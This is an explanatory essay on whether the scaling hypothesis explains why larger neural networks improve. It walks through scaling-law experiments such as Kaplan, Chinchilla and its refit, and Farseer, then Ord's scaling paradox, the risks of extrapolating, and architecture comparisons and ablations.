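# Does the scaling hypothesis explain why large neural networks keep improving?

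## What the scaling hypothesis claims and what an explanation would require

The scaling hypothesis holds that simple, uniform neural networks, trained on broad data, keep becoming more capable as their builders scale them up, with little need for new design. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of elementary arithmetic, and it gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Scaling one up means giving it more adjustable numbers, more examples and more computation. A few researchers had held the idea for decades, but it drew wide attention after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 had much the same design, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples typed into its prompt.

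People who argue about the scaling hypothesis are often arguing about different questions. Someone can expect next year's larger networks to do better and still doubt that size made last year's networks better. Even someone who believes both can have no idea why size would help.

### The vocabulary of scaling

Most of the evidence comes from language models. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that actually came next. A model's size is its number of parameters. Nearly all large language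 models since 2018 use a design called the transformer, a stack of identically structured layers that let the model draw on earlier parts of a passage. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters according to a reward for the result.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A standard dense language model, which uses every parameter on every token, needs about six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies about 300 billion tokens of text. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI (2018) argued that the compute used to train a single model, rather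 than chip speed or data centre capacity, was the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one in two has a loss of 1 bit, and one given a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* points out that perplexity depends on how the software splits text into tokens, which makes raw comparisons unreliable between models that split it differently. Measuring bits per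 character is one way to avoid this problem.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives figures for prediction loss on text, warning that they are only illustrative. Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits per character. Knowing how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and knowing spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, generated sentences start to make sense. Human loss is closer to 0.7 bits.

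No predictor can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, the first line of a novel doesn't determine the name of the heroine's dog. Researchers call the lowest possible loss the irreducible loss, and any loss above it the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that relates loss to a model's size, its training data or its training compute. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Gwern uses this one, from the GPT-3 work:

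L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, in units of 10¹⁵ operations a second sustained for a day. The exponent, 0.048, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The coefficient, 2.57, shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope on logarithmic axes. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about a tenth from any starting point. A thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. The law also implies that the loss would approach zero with unlimited compute, which is impossible. A fuller version, L = E + A × C^(−α), adds a constant E for the irreducible loss, so the power law describes only the reducible part.

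Algorithmic progress means reductions in the compute needed to reach a given performance, through better designs, training methods or data. If a new training method halved the compute needed at every scale, the coefficient in the formula above would drop by about 3 percent and the exponent would stay the same. Someone who saw only the resulting model's loss could not tell whether it came from the new method or from twice the compute.

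### Three statements of the idea

The best-known ancestor of the hypothesis is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, for example, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-built detectors of edges and shapes.

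Sutton finds the same sequence each time. Researchers build in what they know, which helps in the short run, but progress then stalls and a rival approach that uses more computation makes a breakthrough. This happens because the price of computation keeps falling. Computing power looks roughly constant during a single research project, so human knowledge seems to be the only thing researchers can add. Over a slightly longer period, methods that can use more computation overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

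Sutton's claim is broader than the scaling hypothesis because it gives search as much weight as learning, and the 1997 chess program relied little on learning. It is much narrower in other ways, since Sutton offers no curve or forecast and does not say that design stops mattering. He notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies one small pattern detector across the whole image. He advises building in "meta-methods" that can discover things, rather than the discoveries themselves.

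Gwern turned the lesson into a claim about how to reach general intelligence. According to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have found an architecture that scales and that they can apply fairly uniformly, such as the transformer, they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern compares this to how human brains resemble scaled-up primate brains. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, scale is necessary but people must still invent the parts. Researchers would reproduce something like a mammalian brain module by module. Each module may be huge, and compute matters partly because it helps researchers search for the right algorithms. This label and description of DeepMind's view come from a rival camp, which inferred them largely from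 the kind of systems DeepMind built.

The third statement is older than either essay, though it reached a wide audience later. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he restated it in an interview, Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and said he still held it. Clever new techniques, on this account, matter very little. Seven things do:

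1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and above all its breadth
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network in a range where training stays stable

Amodei said the hypothesis was "basically the same" as Sutton's and had never been only about language. In 2017 he also had robotics and game-playing systems in mind. By 2026 he saw reinforcement learning follow the same pattern as pretraining, with scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of training time. Patel observed that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known at that point, whereas the curves for pretraining had been public for years.

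### What counts as brute force

Amodei's list does not quite support the advice that the three statements seem to share on a quick reading, which is to buy more computers instead of looking for clever methods. Compute, data and training time are plain quantities, and they overlap, since training a model of fixed size on more tokens takes more compute. The other four entries describe conditions that someone has to get right.

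Data is the hardest case. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of narrow, literary text, and that getting better at that text did not carry over well to other kinds. Generalisation came when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages. GPT-2 also had more text, but Amodei attributes the improvement mainly to the text's variety. If he is right, the improvement depended partly on a person's choice of what to collect, and "more data" is a poor description of what changed.

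In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models bear out the bitter lesson. Sutton called it an interesting question, because the models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of the lesson's pattern, in which methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose. Gwern, by contrast, treats human writing as the ideal raw material because it is rich in logic and causality that a predictor has to absorb. Sutton, who wrote the lesson, and Gwern, one of its most enthusiastic readers, therefore disagree about whether language models, its leading example, actually support it.

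The objective seems less problematic by comparison. Next-token prediction takes a line to state and applies to any text. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (Patel, 2023), Amodei said its attraction was that "it's there for you", while reinforcement learning slows developers down because they must design the reward. Laboratories have since spent heavily on such design. In 2026, Patel objected that if developers must build special practice environments to teach a model to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, the model may lack the core of human learning, and they may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that the environments serve the same purpose as web pages did for GPT-2, which is to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, rather than to cover every skill. If he is right, training on some tasks should improve performance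 on tasks outside the training set.

If an enormous network fails to train without a certain architecture or a trick for numerical stability, then that architecture or trick is as much a cause of the result as the network's size. Amodei tends to describe numerical stability and architecture as obstacles to clear away, after which the network learns on its own. Supporters of the hypothesis also disagree about how much architecture matters. Gwern thought that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, would probably have worked too, and that transformers were mostly a gain in efficiency. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that with such a design "the slope would be different", because it has trouble reaching far back in a text. In the terms above, Gwern's view fits a change of coefficient and Amodei's a change of exponent. A change of exponent matters far more at large scale,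 because the gap between the two designs keeps widening.

"Brute force" in this debate can fairly be read as using no knowledge about any particular task. Normalisation, next-token prediction and the transformer all meet that standard, while a broad collection of human writing is debatable and a purpose-built spreadsheet exercise probably fails. But this reading lets supporters add conditions to the hypothesis, and the more they add, the easier it becomes to blame a failure on one of them. In 2023 Amodei thought it very unlikely that progress would stop, but he offered possible reasons in case it did: too little data, too little compute, the wrong architecture, or an objective in which many unimportant tokens outweigh a few essential ones. Each reason is reasonable, but together they leave few outcomes that would count against the hypothesis, so a test of it has to fix the conditions in advance.

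### Prediction, cause and explanation

A baker who has kept notes for years knows that dough doubles in two hours when the kitchen is cool and in one when it is warm. The baker can use the notes to predict tomorrow's dough very well, but they don't prove that warmth makes it rise faster, because the baker may also buy fresher yeast in summer. The baker could test this by dividing one batch between two bowls and putting one near the oven and the other in the pantry. Even then, the baker might know nothing about yeast. Someone who knows that living cells are fermenting sugar can explain why warmth speeds up the dough, and also that enough heat will kill the cells and stop it rising.

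The scaling hypothesis combines claims of all these kinds. The predictive claim is that more scale will lower loss and raise ability. OpenAI made a modest version of it in its 2018 analysis of compute, writing that in many domains at the time, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance and often complemented advances in algorithms. Loss follows measured curves, but ability is harder to predict. In 2020 Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while the arrival of a specific skill, such as arithmetic, was very hard to foresee. He compared the difference to that between forecasting the climate and forecasting one day's weather. The model with lower loss is also not always the better one. *Perplexity Cannot Always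 Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) presents evidence against trusting perplexity blindly when choosing between models.

The predictive claim could easily have failed. Gwern, who admits that the case for pretraining "never struck me as convincing" before GPT-3, lists several ways. Subtle skills such as logical reasoning might have needed more text than exists. Models might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning anything more abstract, or their performance might have levelled off while still poor because they needed a different architecture. None of this had happened by GPT-3, which is real evidence for the claim, but only over the range people had tried.

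The causal claim is that scale, not design, produced the gains. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern writes that the field's improvement was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". But making better use of hardware is close to a definition of algorithmic progress, so a critic who credits human ingenuity could agree with this statement. Gwern also concedes in a later note that the plainest networks, which he had hoped would replace transformers, remained "distinctly inferior" in practice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a more careful causal claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He grants that modern AI uses a variety of methods, but holds that they mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large corpus. On this view, design still matters as a way to draw on the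 intelligence that scale has already produced.

The explanatory claim is that the hypothesis shows why scale works. Supporters are most tentative about this claim. Gwern offers a mechanism only as a conjecture, introducing it with "I would suggest". In this account, a large network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, each fitting the data differently. Many of them fit accidents of the data, but their errors differ and average out, so the network as a whole favors simple solutions.

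Which sub-model the network settles on then depends on how demanding the data is. For example, storing a few thousand sums as a list takes less room than storing a procedure for adding, so the memorising sub-models predict better early in training. But internet text contains far too many sums to store. As the examples accumulate, the list grows too large or starts to fail, and eventually the simplest sub-model that still predicts well is one that adds. Gwern extends this reasoning to learning from examples in the prompt, arguing that GPT-2 was too small, or trained on too little data, to find the general solution, while GPT-3 was large enough and trained on enough data to find it.

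The conjecture explains why size and variety of data should have to grow together, which the bare hypothesis does not. But the remark about GPT-2 and GPT-3 came after the fact, and the argument gave no way to predict where between them the change would fall. It also supplies no numbers, so it would fit an exponent of 0.48 as well as one of 0.048. Gwern repeated the idea more briefly in *May 2021 News* (2021), again "as a speculation". A later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), calls the scaling view broadly correct but says that something is clearly missing from the simple story about next-token prediction. One puzzle it raises is that even small language models seem to predict text better than people do, yet perform far worse at real tasks.

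Amodei was blunter when Patel asked him in 2023 why scaling works, replying, "we still don't have a satisfying explanation". He offered a guess, which he described as hand-waving, that language contains a few common patterns, such as nouns and verbs following one another, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones. Each tenfold increase in scale might capture more of the tail. He could not say why the improvement should be so smooth in both parameters and data. In the 2026 interview he raised another puzzle, that models need trillions of tokens while people learn language from vastly fewer words. He guessed that this probably would not matter. That may well be true for someone deciding whether to build a larger model, but a theory of why scale works has to address the difference.

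Each claim needs different evidence. Training runs of increasing size test the predictive claim, and the test is strictest when researchers write down their forecast before the large run begins. Tests of ability show whether anything people care about changes along with the loss. To test the causal claim, researchers hold compute fixed and change the design or the data, or do the reverse. The causal claim is ultimately about the history of frontier models (the most capable of their day), but that history is weaker evidence because developers changed size, data and methods together. The explanatory claim needs a theory that derives the curve from something researchers can measure separately, in the text or in the network, and that predicts where the curve should bend. Comparisons with brains and evolution can also help if they show that learning systems in general benefit from size, not only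 the ones engineers have built.

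## Training runs at increasing size

The evidence for the predictive claim comes from experiments in which researchers train many networks that differ in size or in the amount of training data, record the loss of each one, and fit a curve to the results. They can then use the curve to predict the loss of a network that nobody has built yet. Several groups have done this since 2017 and have repeatedly found smooth curves, though they have also repeatedly corrected each other's numbers.

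### The first curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as the training set grows, for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took subsets of a large dataset, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

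In every domain the error followed a power law over most of the range, but the exponents differed widely: about 0.066 for models that predict words, 0.09 for models that predict characters, 0.13 for translation and 0.3 for speech and images. Doubling the data therefore cut an image classifier's error by about a fifth and a word model's loss by only 4 or 5 percent. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks had not yet reached the power law and did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also described a final region where irreducible error prevents further improvement, though none of their real tasks reached it.

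When their language models began to drift above the trend line, Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning and searched harder for good training settings, which usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it means that the line describes well-tuned networks, and that a researcher who expects a line has a reason to keep tuning until one appears.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied language models, mostly transformers. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' depth and width, the length of the passages and the number of examples in each training step. Loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in tokens and 0.050 in compute, provided that nothing else limited the model.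 At a fixed size, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, which roughly fits the case for simple, uniform networks.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the loss flattening out at the largest scales they tested, though they expected it to do so eventually. Their formulas, like the one from the GPT-3 work, included no minimum loss above zero.

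"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used its loss curves to recommend that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3's rivals grew to 280 billion parameters and beyond while their training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3's.

### Chinchilla and its correction

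Two years later a group at DeepMind concluded that these models were far too large for the text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They worked out the best use of a compute budget in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
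- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. The losses formed a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that had seen too little text on the other.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

On these three estimates, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.73 for model size.

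Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result by training a large model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine they had explored, so the run was a real test of extrapolation. The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely.

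Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers normally shrink it over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, so a model they measured partway through had not yet had its small final adjustments and looked worse than it should have. Later researchers found other causes, summarised in *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026). The two groups also differed in how they counted parameters, counted the last layer's compute and tuned the optimiser. An exponent therefore depends as much on the procedure for training and counting as on the networks.

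The constants in Chinchilla's formula soon needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original constants did not match the points. They also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter. The original margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

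Hoffmann and colleagues had made two mistakes. They rounded the exponents in the published paper, which shifted the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. They also averaged the errors when they should have summed them, which made the fitting software stop too early, as they later confirmed. The new fit changed the formula but strengthened the practical advice, because it gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two estimates and with Chinchilla.

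### Working the formula

The formula gives the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the penalty for a finite network, and the last term is the penalty for finite data. Before rounding, Hoffmann and colleagues' values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Losses are in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

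Take a model of Chinchilla's size. With the original constants, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.3392, or 0.085. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.2849, or 0.142. Adding the floor of 1.693 gives a loss of 1.921. The same arithmetic gives the other entries:

| Model | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
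|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.875 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.852 | 1.931 |
| Ten times both | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The two forecasts of the largest model's loss differ by only 0.08, or about 4 percent, but the curve is so flat here that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.886 takes a hundred times Chinchilla's compute with the replication's constants, but only about three times with the original constants. The fits also differ in how much they predict more text would help compared with more parameters. With the original constants, ten times the text reduces loss by 1.5 times as much as ten times the parameters, while with the replication's constants the two reductions are almost equal.

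### Larger grids and a forecast in advance

The formula adds the size penalty to the data penalty, so it assumes that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested this by training about 1,000 models, using three million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They found that the benefit of data depends on the model's size, and proposed a new law, Farseer, in which the data exponent varies with size. The exponent is about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion, according to their published constants.

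Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to small models and used it to predict the performance of one with 25.1 billion parameters, several times larger than any in the fit. The prediction was off by 0.47 percent. Across all their tests outside the fitted range, Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla formula.

Videau and colleagues at Meta refitted 404 of the Farseer measurements, added 134 configurations of their own and arrived at a simpler law than Farseer's. They kept the Chinchilla formula but raised the sum of its two penalties to a power, k, which makes each penalty depend on the other. Adding k cut the error from 5.17 percent to 0.70 percent when they predicted their own largest runs from smaller ones, but it made little difference on the original Chinchilla measurements. Farseer's law did worse than theirs in most tests, though Videau and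 colleagues say they had trouble fitting it, even with Farseer's own software.

The two analyses contradict each other on how the best number of tokens per parameter changes as compute grows. Li and colleagues conclude that it rises. Videau and colleagues find that it falls in the same group's runs but rises on their own grid. A good fit to the loss evidently doesn't establish even whether the ratio should rise or fall.

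In all these tests, the researchers knew the result, or could have known it, before they published a prediction. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, instead published a forecast loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The model had 129 billion parameters but used only 16 billion of them on each token. Its final loss was lower than forecast, so the prediction was off, though the model did better than expected. Marin has also released the models, training recipe and plot data from Delphi, its suite of scaling runs, so outsiders can redo the fits (model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*).

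### Diminishing returns and the scaling paradox

Scaling laws usually appear as straight lines on logarithmic axes, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. The line can therefore look like steady progress even though equal reductions in loss take more and more compute. If the exponent is 0.05 and the loss has no floor, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, an increase of about a million times. Starting from a loss of 4, the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.14, while the twentieth adds half a million times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by 0.07.

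In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks why anyone found the scaling laws impressive. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the computation it needs grows faster than about the third power. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute, and in most fields people would expect that large an increase in resources to bring a visible improvement. Ord concludes that the laws are proof of "poor but predictable scaling". In Ord's view, better algorithms don't change this, because they lower the constant factor but not the exponent.

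Part of the steepness comes from the choice of measure, because the reducible loss falls faster than the total. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), when a developer splits compute optimally, the reducible loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). The replication's constants make that about 0.18, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and Ord's 20th power becomes closer to a 6th power. More generally, leaving out the irreducible loss can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

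This supports Ord's opponents less than it first seems to. If a model's loss is 1.974 and the floor is 1.817, no amount of compute can halve the total loss. Fifty times the compute lowers it to about 1.9.

Ord's answer to the paradox is that progress can be impressive per year but not per dollar. In 2020, companies could still spend much more on training. Even if the necessary runs were thousands of times larger than any before, a large company could pay for them, and the result might be a system able to do much of the world's work. Financial returns could also rise much faster than accuracy does. This explains why people paid for larger runs even though the cost of further improvement rose steeply.

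A different reply is that small gains in prediction add up over long tasks. The Interconnects newsletter essay *How scaling changes model behavior* doesn't address Ord directly, but it illustrates this point with an analogy from chip factories. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes 36.8 percent of its attempts. At 99.99 percent, it finishes about 90 percent.

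The arithmetic is sound and shows how a modest change in reliability could look like a new ability, but it doesn't show how much compute the extra nine of reliability would take. If the error rate per step fell with the same exponent as the reducible loss, cutting it tenfold would take about 400,000 times the compute. Nobody has shown that it falls at that rate, since the average loss counts every token and a task may depend on only a few. The reply works if the errors that matter to the task fall much faster than the average loss.

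Ord's argument does not undermine the predictive claim, which is not about cost. It does weaken the common inference that a smooth line on the graphs shows further improvement will be worth the money. The line is good evidence only that the next model will have a lower loss.

### Beyond the last data point

The Farseer grid that Videau and colleagues refitted ends at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Li and colleagues note that leading models often take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasting such a model from the grid means extrapolating to over 2,000 times the compute of its largest run.

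Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how risky it is to extrapolate from such runs. They took four published sets of training runs and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way. They then found other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread arises because the standard software stops short of the best possible fit. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

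These results are compatible with Farseer's half-percent accuracy, because on a flat curve a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. Using the replication's constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by half a percent takes about 45 percent more compute. For a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the same percentage reduction takes more than twice the compute. The curve therefore gives a fairly reliable rough estimate of the next model's loss, but a much less reliable estimate of how much compute a target loss will take.

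The curve may also not be a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best loss at each level of compute bent slightly on logarithmic axes, so forecasts based on their smallest models differed from those based on larger ones. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses 221 runs of public models with at most 4 billion parameters to predict 24 larger ones. A power law missed by 1.34 percent on average, and a quadratic curve by 0.79 percent. Yet a quadratic can hardly be the true law, since far enough out it must either turn upward or plunge. It predicted better because it bent the right way over the range tested, which does not show that it would hold further out.

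The floor is even harder to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 and the replication at 1.82, from much the same models. When Videau and colleagues added their extra power k, the estimated floor dropped from 0.45 to 0.03 for the Farseer runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 for their own. They don't believe the Farseer floor is almost zero. A curve that slows down gradually looks like one approaching a floor until the models get close to the floor, and no model in their grids did. The Farseer law has no fixed floor. Taken literally, its constants imply that an infinitely large network would predict text almost perfectly after reading even a tiny amount of it. That is absurd, yet the same constants were accurate to within half a percent at 25 billion parameters.

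The runs also don't explain the shape of the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues did give a reason for adding three terms. Even the best possible predictor has some loss, the best network of a given size has more, and limited training adds more again. But the theory they cite, which covers much simpler networks, suggests an exponent of 0.5 for size, and they measured 0.34. For data, the best rate in theory was also 0.5, and they measured 0.28. Hestness and colleagues had found the same mismatch in 2017, when most existing theory led them to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1. They suspected that the exponent depends on the task or the data, since very different networks had given them nearly the same exponent.

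## Experiments that change the design or the data

Training one design at larger and larger sizes shows how its loss falls, but not whether a different design or different training text would have done better with the same compute. To find out, researchers change either the design or the text and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same result.

Researchers often express the difference between two designs as a compute multiplier. If an old design needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs half as much, the multiplier is 2. A change that lowers only the coefficient of the scaling law has the same multiplier at every scale, so a developer who keeps the old design in this example can always match the new one by using twice as much compute. A change that improves the exponent has a multiplier that grows with compute. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can easily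 accept constant multipliers, but growing ones are harder to reconcile with it because they mean that how much a model gains from scale depends on its design.

### Recurrent, convolutional and plain networks

Before transformers became dominant, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design. An LSTM carries information forward in a fixed number of values, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues trained both. According to the summary by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the transformers had a better exponent in parameters because they made use of long contexts. Amodei, a co-author of the Kaplan paper, was presumably drawing on this result when he told Patel that a recurrent design would have a different slope. The result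 seems at odds with the earlier work of Hestness and colleagues, who found nearly the same exponent for very different networks.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, made a much broader comparison. They trained about 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, all on the same web text and for the same number of steps. Four of the designs show the range of outcomes:

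| Design | Loss at about 20 million parameters | Loss at about 250 million | Loss at about 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Transformer with a mixture of output layers | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| Dynamic convolutions, which mix each token only with its neighbours | 2.46 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Performer, which approximates the transformer's looking back at lower cost | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 |

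The convolutional network matches the transformer at the smallest size but falls far behind as the models grow, although its largest version here does more than twice as much computation per pass. The mixture design is ahead at every size, but its lead halves from the smallest size to the largest. Tay and colleagues fitted a slope to each design's improvement with compute. The standard transformer had the steepest, at 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a simpler convolutional network and 0.25 for the Performer. The slopes show that many plausible designs gain much less from scale than the transformer does, but they are not the exponents of a compute-optimal scaling law, because every model had the same number of training steps, whether or not that suited it.

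The plainest design is the fully connected network, or MLP, in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) tested MLPs on images, where they have no built-in knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together. With enough scale they reached 93 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This supports Sutton's lesson, since computation made up for the missing knowledge, but it leaves open how much more compute that takes. The best use of compute for MLPs also put more of it into extra examples than earlier work had found for other designs. Tay and colleagues compared designs at equal numbers of training steps, which may therefore have been unfair to the MLP-Mixer, a close relative of the MLP, whose slope was 0.32.

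Knowledge that designers build into a network can also steepen the curve if it fits the task. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes two cases. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that networks predicting the forces between atoms have better exponents when their design respects the symmetries of physical space. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on artificial languages built from nested phrases. Convolutional networks improved faster than transformers because the structure of convolutional networks matched the way the languages were generated. Real text has no such simple generating process for a designer to copy, which may be why convolutions did well on the artificial languages but badly on the web text that Tay and colleagues used.

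### Taking the transformer apart

In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one ingredient to see how much it matters. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

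| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the network marks word order) | 1.44 |
| Normalising the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler formula for that normalisation | 1.09 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
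| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Even these modest figures overstate the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reversing four of the newer choices at once. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare reversing one choice at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would probably do worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates the newer engine's value.

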